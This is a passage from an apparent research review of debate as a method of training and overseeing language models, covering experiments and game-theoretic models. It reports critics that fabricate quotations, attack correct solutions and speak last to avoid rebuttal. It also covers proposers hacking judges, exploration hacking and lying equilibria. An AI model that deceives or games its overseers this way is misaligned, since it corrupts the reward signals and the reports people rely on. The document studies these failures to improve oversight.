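In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues started with a proposer instructed to reach a wrong final answer through a subtle mistake and to convince the judge that the answer was right. Its reward was still the judge's verdict.

At first accuracy was much lower than usual. The proposer made unexplained leaps and sometimes revealed its instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems instead. Peak accuracy was close to that of proposers with ordinary instructions. With the weakened judge, this was true even when the researchers also told the critic to mislead. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake.

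This is the most direct evidence so far that training can get a proposer to stop lying, but here stopping required an unusually small change. The instructions told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in private before deciding where to plant the error, so it usually had its best attempt at the answer already and only had to leave out the error. A proposer that bluffs because it doesn't know the answer would have to learn the mathematics first, and until then it would have no better answer to give if it stopped bluffing.

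Proposers trained alone also abandoned the instruction to lie, so the critic doesn't explain the change either. The judge's ability to spot deliberate mistakes was apparently enough. In the next stage, the proposers without a critic turned to hacking the judge, while those with one were much more resistant. With the weakened judge, a lone proposer that had been told to lie hacked more slowly than one with ordinary instructions. It spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, and the researchers think its reward was by then so high that exploits could add less.

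An instruction is also easier to override than behavior learned in training. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave for future work models that learned to deceive in earlier training.

### Convincing the judge carries over better than mathematics

Kenton and colleagues also repeated some of the training on only a fifth of the problems. With true answers as the reward, the model improved faster on the training problems but did worse on new ones, as expected with fewer examples, and the gap between the two widened a great deal. When a lone proposer trained against the judge, the gap in reward widened only a little. The proposer had learned something about winning approval that worked almost as well on new problems.

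The researchers attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every question, whereas each mathematical method helps with only some problems. Knowing how to count the orders in which a secretary can type letters helps little with a problem about triangles, but announcing that the critic found no flaws works equally well for both. They add that a fairly small number of problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore disproportionately affect the whole run.

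This is evidence for the earlier worry that a single rhetorical habit can raise the debater's reward on every question. Working out the answer also raises reward on every question, but the model must learn its many parts separately, while an exploit may have only one part.

However, a small gap in reward could reflect legitimate skill as well as exploits, because clear layout and complete explanations also help convince a judge and carry over from one problem to the next. The runs without a critic also can't show whether the advantage persists against an opponent, although in the main experiment the gap was small under debate too.

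### What the opponent has to do

An opponent could help just by giving the judge a rival case to compare, or by answering what the proposer said. In an earlier self-play experiment, Arnesen and colleagues found more evidence that opponents help by giving a rival case.

In "Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy", Arnesen et al. trained Llama 3 8B to defend assigned answers to questions about stories, with a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with debaters that had completed self-play training than with the same model before self-play. Training also made consultants, which argue for an answer without an opponent, more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

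By the end of training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters that won most often with the training judge also won most often with GPT-4o, which was not used in training, and the correlation between their win rates was 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the peculiarities of one judge.

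Yet the debaters' replies to each other seem to have done little to improve the judge's accuracy. The judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, where neither side could respond to the other, as after two-round debates. When the researchers paired speeches by two consultants on opposite sides, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debates and 68% for a single consultant. In this setting, most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge evidence for both answers.

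Comparison alone worked badly when Kenton and colleagues used it as a training reward. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to hack this judge faster than it learned to hack a judge that read a single solution. Arnesen and colleagues had used side-by-side comparison only to evaluate consultants trained separately, so no model had been optimised against it. The two speeches they compared also always defended different answers, one of them correct. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may both be right or both be wrong, and the judge must then choose between them on other grounds, such as style.

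So the proposer probably needs a critic that responds to its answer. It is less clear whether the critic also has to learn, because the two relevant studies disagree. Kenton and colleagues did preliminary runs in which the critic stayed frozen while the proposer trained, and the results were similar to or worse than having no critic. They concluded that training the two together is essential. Arcadia Alignment selected among samples instead of training, and found that an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one that chose its most damaging critiques.

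One likely reason for the difference is the amount of optimisation. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a fixed scoring system whose weaknesses don't change. Kenton and colleagues suspect that sufficiently strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Choosing the best of 20 solutions is weak optimisation compared with a full training run, and it can't discover a phrase that makes the critic ineffective on every problem. A frozen critic might therefore help at first but stop helping as optimisation gets stronger, and Arcadia Alignment's experiment would have covered only the first stage.

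The two studies also used their critics differently. Arcadia Alignment scored each solution by averaging the judge's verdicts over 50 critiques, so one poor critique did little harm. A follow-up analysis posted beneath its report found that most of the benefit of extra critiques and rebuttals came from this averaging, and very little from picking the strongest ones, except on coding problems where the proposer could reply. Kenton and colleagues generally sampled one critique for each solution. The judge then voted eight times but read the same critique each time, so if the critic missed the mistake, the critique didn't help with any of the eight votes.

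Finally, the frozen critics may have been less aggressive. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede. In the DeepMind runs, the critic conceded often early in training but rarely later. If the frozen critics began with the same tendency, they would have kept it throughout, and a proposer facing them would often have effectively had no opponent.

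## What training does to the debater that attacks the answer

Training improves the critic's honesty less than it improves the proposer's accuracy. In the two experiments that trained proposers and critics together, critics learned to attack both correct and wrong solutions, and weak judges often believed them.

### Attacks on every solution

Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) trained debaters on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. As in the DeepMind study, the proposer wrote a solution of its own choosing and the critic attacked it. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic spoke again. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both roles, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer without a critic and another with a reward for correct answers.

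Proposer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate ended between the two comparison runs, as the researchers had hoped. But in the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 updates, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The transcripts show that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, usually as incomplete or inadequate, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and denounce the solution only in its closing statement, after the proposer's only chance to reply had passed.

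A repeat of the experiment used Qwen, a stronger judge that was almost always right at the start of training. With Qwen as the judge, the different training methods produced similar proposer accuracy. Like the earlier judge, Qwen came to reject more correct solutions as training went on, but the increase was slower and smaller.

Wells and colleagues attribute this failure to the rules of the game. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no incentive to be honest about a correct one. It also speaks last in both versions, so nobody can answer its final attack. The researchers distinguish the rules on turns and rewards, which shape where training can lead, from prompts and initial weights, which set where it starts. Because they blame the rules, they expect the failure to recur with other models and other kinds of problem.

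The researchers suggest either penalising the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, or having both debaters write their closing statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would produce a robust game or just reveal subtler failures one after another. The penalty requires somebody to decide whether the criticism was baseless. If the same weak judge decides, a persuasive proposer could get the critic punished for a sound objection.

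The published curves come from a single random seed, although the team's other runs were consistent with them. The researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the lone proposer, and they had not yet tried keeping the critic fixed while the proposer learns. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen had already nearly mastered these problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues capped the length of its reasoning. These limitations make the comparison between proposers uncertain. The finding about the critic is better supported, because it appeared with both judges and is easy to see in the transcripts, even though the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth.

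### Why bluffing pays

An honest critic can win only when the solution is wrong. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of wrong solutions once the critic points out the mistake, and accepts 30% of baseless attacks on correct ones. If the proposer is right half the time, a critic that concedes whenever the solution is correct wins 45% of its debates, and one that always attacks wins 60%. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, the honest critic wins only 9%, and the one that always attacks wins 36%.

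A critic depends more on bluffing as the proposer gets better. This may be one reason the problem was so severe in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, where the proposer was usually right from the start.

When the solution is correct, the critic has no honest way to win, so if it learns to lie, training hasn't overlooked a better honest strategy in favour of a lie that was easier to find. Only debates about wrong solutions let the critic choose between a true objection and a false one that might both succeed, so only those debates can test which is easier to find.

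In some of those debates, trained critics do find the true objection. One problem in the DeepMind study is to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The proposer worked out a lower limit for one sum and assumed that the sum could reach it, which gave an answer of about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that a cubic equation must have three positive roots, but has only one real root at that limit. The objection is correct, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution. At a similar stage of training, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem was self-contradictory. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim.

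The critic also has to be capable of finding a true objection. In its selection experiment, Arcadia Alignment examined ten programming problems individually. On five of them, choosing the most damaging critiques made the proposer more accurate, and the stronger critiques were better at identifying a specific input that makes the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critique could not identify such an input, and selecting for damage made the proposer less accurate. This fits the earlier argument that training reinforces whatever a model can already produce. Training can make a critic better at finding real counterexamples if it already finds them sometimes. Otherwise, training can only make the critic better at sounding as if it has found one.

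### How the proposer can improve anyway

Proposer accuracy kept rising while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Arcadia Alignment points out that the judge's accuracy doesn't have to rise for the proposer to improve, as long as its verdicts remain informative on average. Correct solutions only need to keep winning more often than wrong ones.

Wells and colleagues had the proposer write eight solutions to each problem and compared their rewards only with each other. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but only 10% and 2% after the critic learns to bluff. A correct solution is then five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so updates still favour correct solutions on average.

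However, the signal is much weaker, because the gap in win rates, *H* − *L*, has fallen from 50 percentage points to 8. If six of the eight solutions are correct, the judge will reject all eight about half the time, and the proposer then learns nothing from that problem. A critic that won every debate would stop the proposer from learning at all. The proposer can therefore keep learning when the critic lies a good deal, but only while the judge still resists some of the lies.

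### Limiting what the critic can write

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind ran into that limit in early trials that let critics write as much as they liked. They report that the critic began writing much more and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, while the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Mainly because of this experience, they think debate training probably ends in judge hacking unless the trainer restricts the players.

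Their remedy was to limit the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a larger penalty the further it went over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Proposer accuracy followed a similar course under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debates, but accuracy remained stable.

The limits kept the critic from overwhelming the judge but did not make it honest. With the ordinary judge, it learned to point out steps the proposer had actually skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but the critic's reward is its share of the votes, so it still gets a reward of 0.125 for winning one.

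Instructions made no lasting difference either. The "Honest Broker" prompt told the critic that misleading the judge would be a failure in its role, while another prompt asked it for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Critics trained under the two prompts ended up behaving the same way. This fits the distinction Wells and colleagues draw, since the prompts changed the critic's initial behavior but not the behavior it learned from the reward.

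The critic mostly bluffed when it argued to the weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to keep its answer short. It regularly fabricated quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Almost all of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes. The critic easily swayed the judge, even though the judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations against it. Software could also have checked them, as it did in the story debates by Khan and colleagues.

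Letting the proposer reply brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics. The proposer could also reply in the longer debates run by Wells and colleagues, but the critic then spoke again, and the judge came to reject correct solutions. Having the last word may matter more than the number of turns, although the two studies also used different models, judges and length limits.

The roles differed most clearly in the runs where Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer stopped making deliberate mistakes and solved the problems. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors, which the judge kept believing. The same network played both roles before the same judge, so the most likely explanation is that telling the truth made it easier for the proposer to win but not for a critic facing a correct solution.

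### Rewarding the critic for the truth

In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues removed this difference in incentives. They froze a proposer and used the correct answers to train two critics. One was rewarded for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. The other was rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and attack wrong ones. The first learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems, while the second improved slowly.

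This is close to a direct test of whether honest argument is hard to find. In ordinary debate training, a critic may lie because lying earns more reward or because it hasn't found an honest argument that works. Here the true verdict always earned the reward. The first critic showed that the model could learn to tell which verdict was true, but training was slow to find arguments that would lead the judge to that verdict. In ordinary training, unrestricted critics quickly learned to win almost every debate.

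The comparison favours the pessimists, but the two tasks differ in more than honesty. The ordinary critic only had to get the judge to say no, while the truth-rewarded critic had to work out which verdict was correct and then argue for it, learning both from the judge's noisy verdicts. Because its reward depended only on the verdict, the truth-rewarded critic was also free to exploit the judge's weaknesses in support of the truth. Its slow progress may therefore reflect the difficulty of moving the judge in both directions as much as the difficulty of honest argument.

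The critic rewarded for true verdicts may also have had less room to improve. In an earlier example, the judge accepted 75 of 100 solutions and judged 80 of the 100 correctly. An ordinary critic would start with a reward of 0.25 and could gain up to 0.75, while a critic rewarded for true verdicts would start at 0.80 and could gain only 0.20. Kenton and colleagues warn that rewards are not directly comparable across their experiments. They did not report a matching critic rewarded for false verdicts, which would have shown whether lies are faster to learn under the same conditions.

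They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to provide a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its answer. The second possibility relates to one of the conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that the judge must treat the critic's position as a claim to check. If the judge doesn't re-examine its own answer, a critic that has the correct one is little help.

This reward would not be a practical remedy even if it had worked well, because it requires the correct answers, and a trainer who had those could reward the proposer directly. Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, which doesn't require the correct answers. In preliminary runs, this did no better than training the proposer alone, and may have done worse.

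*When Debate Fails* gives another reason to doubt that better incentives are enough. The researchers trained its second player, the estimator, to give probabilities that matched the truth as judged by a much stronger model, so it gained nothing by rejecting claims. The two players also had separate weights. They still fell into exploitative or uninformative play. But both models had only about a billion parameters, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. More capable models might do better under the same rules.

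### Whether it matters if the critic lies

Kenton and colleagues argue that a lying critic can be part of a successful method. They compare it to a defence attorney, who argues hard for the client whether or not the client is guilty. Developers will use only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's job is to attack that answer as strongly as possible. A critic that held back whenever the solution looked right might miss a subtle flaw. The critic's advantage in going second also helps, because it forces the proposer to write a solution that can survive whatever attack follows.

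The results for proposers support this argument, since their accuracy rose in both experiments despite dishonest critics. But the critics did not behave as the comparison with lawyers implies, as Kenton and colleagues admit. They attacked real mistakes, but they also used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against "catastrophic" flaws. A lawyer may argue for a guilty client but may not fabricate evidence, as the critic did when it made up quotations for the weakened judge. The researchers write that this behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

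Assigning one debater to attack the other's answer also departs from Irving and colleagues' hope that both debaters would be honest, which relied on each debater choosing its own answer. Wells and colleagues found that when each debater proposed a solution, the two often gave essentially the same one, and then either agreed or argued about trivial details. This resembles the ties that Irving had wondered about as a possible attractor. Ties may be a good sign for honesty, but they give the judge little to decide and training little to reinforce. Using a proposer and a critic avoids this problem because they always have something to argue about.

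A more serious objection is that the same weights produce both the answers and the criticism, so developers cannot discard what the model learned as a critic. Kenton and colleagues want to prevent reward hacking mainly because a model that repeatedly earns reward for getting around its users' intentions may come to do so in general. They apply this argument to coding agents that tamper with tests, but a critic that earns reward for inventing errors seems to be a similar case.

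Nobody has measured whether training as a critic makes a model less honest elsewhere. The proposer's first answers in the DeepMind debates did not contain the judge exploits seen in proposers trained alone, which suggests the model can keep the two roles apart to some extent. Giving the critic separate weights would more safely keep its habits out of the model people use. Kenton and colleagues mention this option because the roles may interfere with each other's learning, but it would double the memory needed for the weights.

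Word limits can also block honest criticism. A hundred words were enough to explain why a cubic equation had too few roots, but may not be enough to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof or a research plan. A false accusation is often shorter than an explanation of a real flaw, so a tight limit could remove more honest criticism than dishonest. Kenton and colleagues accept that their limits may have kept the critic from raising substantive objections, and that the judge may then have missed subtle flaws. They hope that better rules or stronger judges will allow longer critiques, but in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, a stronger judge slowed the judge hacking without stopping it.

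Finally, the attorney argument assumes that nobody needs the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that developers could sometimes run the full debate on a deployed model to catch bad behaviour. The critic's honesty would then matter a great deal, because a critic that flags every answer doesn't help anyone find the bad ones.

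## Whether training settles on honesty once it gets there

A proposer that has learned to argue honestly may not keep doing so. Irving and colleagues described how it could relapse. Both debaters learn to be honest and get good at pointing out flaws along the way. Once neither lies, they get no more practice at exposing lies and forget how. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

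The researchers also raised a separate worry that real debaters will only ever come close to optimal play, which may not bring them close to honesty. They hoped that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss an argument but would not mislead the judge on purpose, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

### A critic that may stop checking

Both worries show up in a toy game where the proposer either argues honestly or uses an exploit, and the critic either checks the argument for flaws or makes a routine objection without checking. The exploit wins 90% of debates when the critic doesn't check and 30% when the critic does. Honest argument wins 60% either way. If the critic checks with probability *q*, the exploit wins 0.9 − 0.6*q* of the time, so lying wins more often than honest argument only when *q* is below one half.

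If the proposer lies with probability *x*, checking raises the critic's win rate by 0.6*x*. The critic therefore has a good reason to check while lies are common, but none once they stop. At that point the rewards no longer push the checking rate *q* in either direction, but noise in the judge's votes can still move it, as can updates meant for the proposer if both roles share weights.

How bad the relapse is depends on how far *q* has slipped. Suppose that at each update the log-odds of a choice move in proportion to how much more often it wins than the alternative. (This rule, multiplicative weights, resembles the earlier softmax update, but it doesn't slow down when a choice becomes very rare or nearly certain.) The log-odds of lying then change at a rate of 0.3 − 0.6*q*, and the log-odds of checking at a rate of 0.6*x*. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that, for very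 small steps, the quantity

(1 − *x*)² *q*(1 − *q*)

stays constant. If the proposer is almost perfectly honest when *q* slips below one half, lying climbs to a peak of 1 − 2√(*q*(1 − *q*)) before the critic catches up.

| Critic's checking rate before the relapse | Peak rate of lying | Critic's checking rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 60% |
| 10% | 40% | 90% |
| 1% | 80% | 99% |

A relapse into lying hardly matters if the critic checks slightly too rarely, but it is serious if the critic has almost stopped checking, though the relapse also retrains the critic to check. By the same formula, some lying early in a run can be useful. If training starts with the proposer lying half the time and the critic checking 10% of the time, the critic ends up checking 98% of the time. If it starts with 2% lying and 45% checking, the critic ends up checking only 61% of the time, and a small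 drift would make lying profitable again.

Irving and colleagues noticed a similar tension when they discussed debaters that might manipulate the judge. Training is safer if debaters stay honest throughout, and also if debate can correct a sudden large defection. A run that relies only on debaters staying honest probably won't recover from a large disturbance.

In the toy game, both players can also be close to optimal while the proposer still lies often. If the critic checks 75% of the time and the proposer lies 20% of the time, the proposer's best response is never to lie and the critic's is always to check, but either player would gain only three percentage points by switching alone.

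### When checking has a price

The example so far assumes that checking an honest argument doesn't reduce the critic's chance of winning. In practice, the critic may spend its hundred words questioning a sound step and make the proposer look more reliable. Suppose, then, that an honest argument wins 70% of the time when the critic checks it and 60% otherwise, while the exploit's win rates stay the same.

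Full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. If the proposer never lies, the critic does best by never checking, and the proposer then does best by lying. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player randomizes at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by switching. The proposer is indifferent between lying and honesty when 0.9 − 0.6*q* = 0.6 + 0.1*q*, so the critic checks with probability *q* = 3/7. The critic gains 60 points by exposing a lie and loses 10 by checking an honest argument, so it is indifferent when 60*x* = 10(1 − *x*), which means the proposer lies with probability *x* = 1/7.

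Training could therefore work as intended and reach the equilibrium, but still leave a proposer that lies in one debate out of seven. The rate depends on how many points a needless check loses compared with how many a useful one gains. If a needless check lost two points instead of ten, the proposer would lie only about 3% of the time.

### When exposure barely matters

The judge may also give the critic little credit for exposing a lie. It might not follow the refutation, or it might prefer the proposer's confident tone. The next table uses the same win rates as the previous example, except for how often the exploit wins after the critic exposes it.

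| Exposed exploit's win rate | Critic checks | Proposer lies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 65% | 86% | 29% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

The proposer lies slightly more often as the win rate rises, reaching about a third of the time just below 70%. Above 70%, an exposed exploit beats an honest argument that has survived a check, so the proposer does best by always lying, whatever the critic does.

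In the last row, lying is the best strategy available, not just a local optimum that longer training might escape. Even a perfect training algorithm would find it. Only changing the game could help, for example by adding a better honest argument, like the careful one in the earlier softmax example, or by using a judge that responds to refutations. Two training runs could show the same rise in lying, one because training is stuck at a local optimum and the other because it has found the best strategy in a game that rewards lying. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure how much the judge's verdict changes when the critic exposes a real flaw.

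### Why training can go in circles

Even if an equilibrium has an acceptable amount of lying, training may not settle there. In the version with a penalty for checking, suppose the proposer starts out lying 2% of the time and the critic checks at its equilibrium rate of 43%. Most checks find no lie, so the critic checks less. Lying then earns more reward than honesty, so the proposer lies more often, which makes checking worthwhile again. As the critic checks more, honesty becomes the better choice, and both players return to where they began. With multiplicative weights and very small steps, the lying rate swings between 2% and about 41% in each cycle, and the checking rate between about 18% and 71%.

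This happens in a large class of games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, one in which every player uses all of its options some of the time. The players learn by methods such as multiplicative weights, which favour whatever has earned the most so far but include a penalty that keeps players from committing completely. The paper proves that play almost always returns repeatedly to points arbitrarily close to where it started. Using a different penalty changes the path but doesn't stop the cycling.

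Something like conservation of energy explains the loops. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) identifies a quantity that corresponds to the players' total distance from equilibrium and stays constant during learning. Because that distance can't shrink, the players circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

Over a full cycle, the proposer in the toy game lies exactly one time in seven on average. Earlier theorists found such averages reassuring because they converge to the equilibrium. But developers deploy the model from a single moment in training, when it could be lying 2% of the time or 41%.

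Real updates make matters worse because each finite step follows the direction of the loop for slightly too long and lands a little outside it. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how play under multiplicative weights then drifts out to extreme strategies and fluctuates there, even when the equilibrium is fully mixed. In debate, this would mean long spells of almost perfect honesty interrupted by bursts of lying.

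Training behaves differently in the other two versions of the game. When the critic loses nothing by checking, Mertikopoulos and colleagues' results imply that lying dies out, but they don't determine how often the critic keeps checking. When exposure barely matters, the only equilibrium is a pure one in which the debater lies, and learning converges to it. Training settles more reliably in this version than in the other two.

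These theorems assume a separate score for each option, which language models don't have, so they show what could go wrong in debate training without showing that it will.

### Ways to stop the circling

One remedy for the cycling is a penalty that many trainers already use. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the cycling results to games played over several turns with hidden information. They then changed the rewards so that each player loses reward for moving away from a reference strategy and gains reward when its opponent does. Play then converges, but to a slightly different equilibrium. If the reference strategies in the toy game are lying half the time and checking half the time, and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, play settles at 21% lying and 62% checking instead of 14% and 43%, with the extra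 lying coming from the reference strategy.

Perolat and colleagues also found a way to reach the equilibrium of the original game. Once play has settled, the trainer makes the new strategies the reference and repeats the process, and the successive results converge to that equilibrium. In the toy game, this still means lying one time in seven, because the method doesn't change the payoffs.

Another remedy is an opponent pool, in which debaters sometimes face earlier versions of each other. The critic then keeps practising against old lies. Suppose 10% of the critic's debates are against old proposers that lied half the time. The critic now gains by checking even if the current proposer lies less than before, so the current proposer's equilibrium rate of lying falls from 14% to about 10%. If the share of old opponents is 30%, their lies alone occur in 15% of debates, slightly more than the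 one in seven needed to make checking worthwhile. The critic then always gains by checking, and the current proposer has no reason to lie.

Practising against earlier versions of the proposer prepares a critic only if the old lies resemble the ones the proposer might try next. A critic that has faced a hundred earlier versions may still have no answer to a new exploit. Irving and colleagues mention these opponent pools as a remedy that isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained with a pool, but later versions did not.

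A trainer can also let the critic learn faster than the proposer. Perolat and colleagues note that a player's strategy can converge if its opponent always plays a best response, the strategy that does best against the player's current one. In the toy game with costly checking, a proposer facing such a critic gains by lying more often until it lies one time in seven. Beyond that point the critic starts checking, and the proposer loses by lying more. Its rate of lying therefore stays near one in seven instead of cycling. The most developed theory of debate training relies on a similar arrangement.

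### A lie that nobody can locate

That theory began with the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor. If the rules require him to pick one claim to attack, he will usually pick a true one and lose. In the toy game, this is an exploit that checking can't expose, so it wins 90% of the time whatever the critic does. Obfuscated arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take this as a sign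 that debaters may be drawn to them in some settings.

Their protocol changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the next round. She earns reward if she predicts the direction of his error correctly, and larger errors earn her more. After the last round, the judge settles a claim small enough to check directly.

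Bob no longer needs to find the flaw. In the example with ten intervals, he can say that each claim has a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so whichever she picks is probably true and his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither debater can locate.

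### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees about this game. An honest prover can secure a minimum payoff against any estimator if her argument meets two conditions. For every prover, some estimator using limited extra computation holds her average payoff down to roughly that minimum times the fraction of her answers that are correct. A prover facing such an estimator gets a higher average payoff by being right more often.

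The first condition is that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim her argument might lead to. The second is stability, which rules out arguments that small errors could overturn. If each subclaim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some modest number *ρ*. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has *ρ* = 4. A long chain of deductions in which every step must hold is much less stable. An honest prover with an unstable argument may lose, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, so the protocol errs toward rejecting answers.

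The paper's 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The 2026 version corrects the error with a new definition.

The researchers use a Stackelberg equilibrium to turn these guarantees into a statement about training. In this equilibrium, the leader, here the prover, commits to the strategy that does best given how the follower will respond. The follower sees that strategy and plays a best response. If the two conditions hold on nearly every question, and play is close enough to such an equilibrium, the prover's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5*ε*.

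The theorem's guarantee requires training to be very precise. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds of recursion, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4⁴, or 1/256. To guarantee more than 95% accuracy, *ε* must be 1%. Each condition may then fail on at most about one question in 25,600, and both players must be within 0.00004 of the best they can do, on a scale from −1 to 1. These are worst-case bounds, so training might do well with much less precision, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

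The proof also shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists, not that an estimator could learn to be good from the rewards in the game. It constructs the estimator by gradient descent, but each step uses the correct answers, and the researchers point out that nobody could run the procedure. The bound on the estimator's size grows by more than a factor of eight with each additional subclaim per round, so the guarantee suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

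Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best response. They add that trainers can tell whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, which stays below a known threshold if the prover can't make good arguments. But a dishonest prover could also earn a high payoff if the estimator hasn't learned to respond, and trainers couldn't identify the cause from the payoff alone.

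Small rewards are another obstacle. Under the older rules, with ten subclaims and three rounds, a critic that picks at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in a thousand debates, so useful training signals are equally rare. Under the new protocol, the number of debates needed grows with *ρ* instead, and with *ρ* = 4 it would be on the order of 64. This improvement applies only to arguments that are already stable.

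### What the safety case takes for granted

Before this protocol was published, Buhl and colleagues wrote a safety case around it that lists each assumption about training. Their claim that training reaches an approximate equilibrium depends on three others. First, some pair of models that could realistically exist must be able to play the equilibrium. Second, training must have stopped at a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from small changes. Third, that local equilibrium must also be roughly a global one, where neither player gains from large changes.

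A proof about the protocol would support the first claim. For the second, the researchers suggest showing that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable. The third has the weakest support. Computers can quickly solve small leader-and-follower games written as a table of options, but debate between language models isn't such a game, and the researchers say this leaves considerable uncertainty about gradient descent. They think the main way a training run could stop in the wrong place is exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids some strategies. They describe this view as "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

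Their argument therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models have tried the highly rewarded strategies. They don't know how to obtain these guarantees, which they call a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the critic probably wasn't overlooking a strong reply.

The toy game suggests also running that test in the other direction, by freezing the critic and training the proposer. An honest proposer facing a critic that has forgotten how to check would pass the original test, because a better critic would have no lies to expose. In the reversed test, the proposer would start lying again, which would reveal the critic's weakness.

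Buhl and colleagues also plan to continue debate training after deployment, so that the system's error rate doesn't drift as its tasks change. This makes sense if training has settled. But if the debaters are circling a mixed equilibrium, more training will keep them circling, and the error rate will rise and fall while the model is in use. Their plan limits the damage by applying only to settings where a few mistakes can't cause a catastrophe.

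### Earlier and later debaters compared

The best evidence on cycling comes from the DeepMind mathematics study. Cycling can't be detected from self-play win rates, because they may stay level while both players keep changing. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model during training and had each proposer debate critics from 5% of the training steps earlier and 5% later.

Later proposers did better than earlier ones against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training. Later critics did better than earlier ones against the same proposer for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither role improved consistently. Accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the time the proposers stopped improving, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

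If the debaters had been cycling, each new version should have kept beating its opponent's recent versions. That pattern faded, which is good evidence against fast cycles. It is weaker evidence against slow cycles, which would show up only in matches between versions from far apart in training. The reduced learning rate in the debate runs would also make any cycle take four times as many updates. The comparison used one version of debate, with critics limited to 100 words.

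The run also did not create the conditions for the relapse that Irving and colleagues described, which requires lies to become so rare that the critic gets no practice. Even at its peak, the proposer got about a quarter of new problems wrong, so the critic always had real mistakes to find.

The critic's tendency to attack every argument may also have helped prevent cycling. Suppose attacking an honest argument lowers its win rate from 60% to 45%, because the judge sometimes believes a baseless objection. The critic then gains by attacking whether or not the proposer lies. An exposed exploit still wins only 30% of the time, so the proposer does better by being honest. The game therefore has a stable equilibrium in which the proposer is honest and the critic always attacks.

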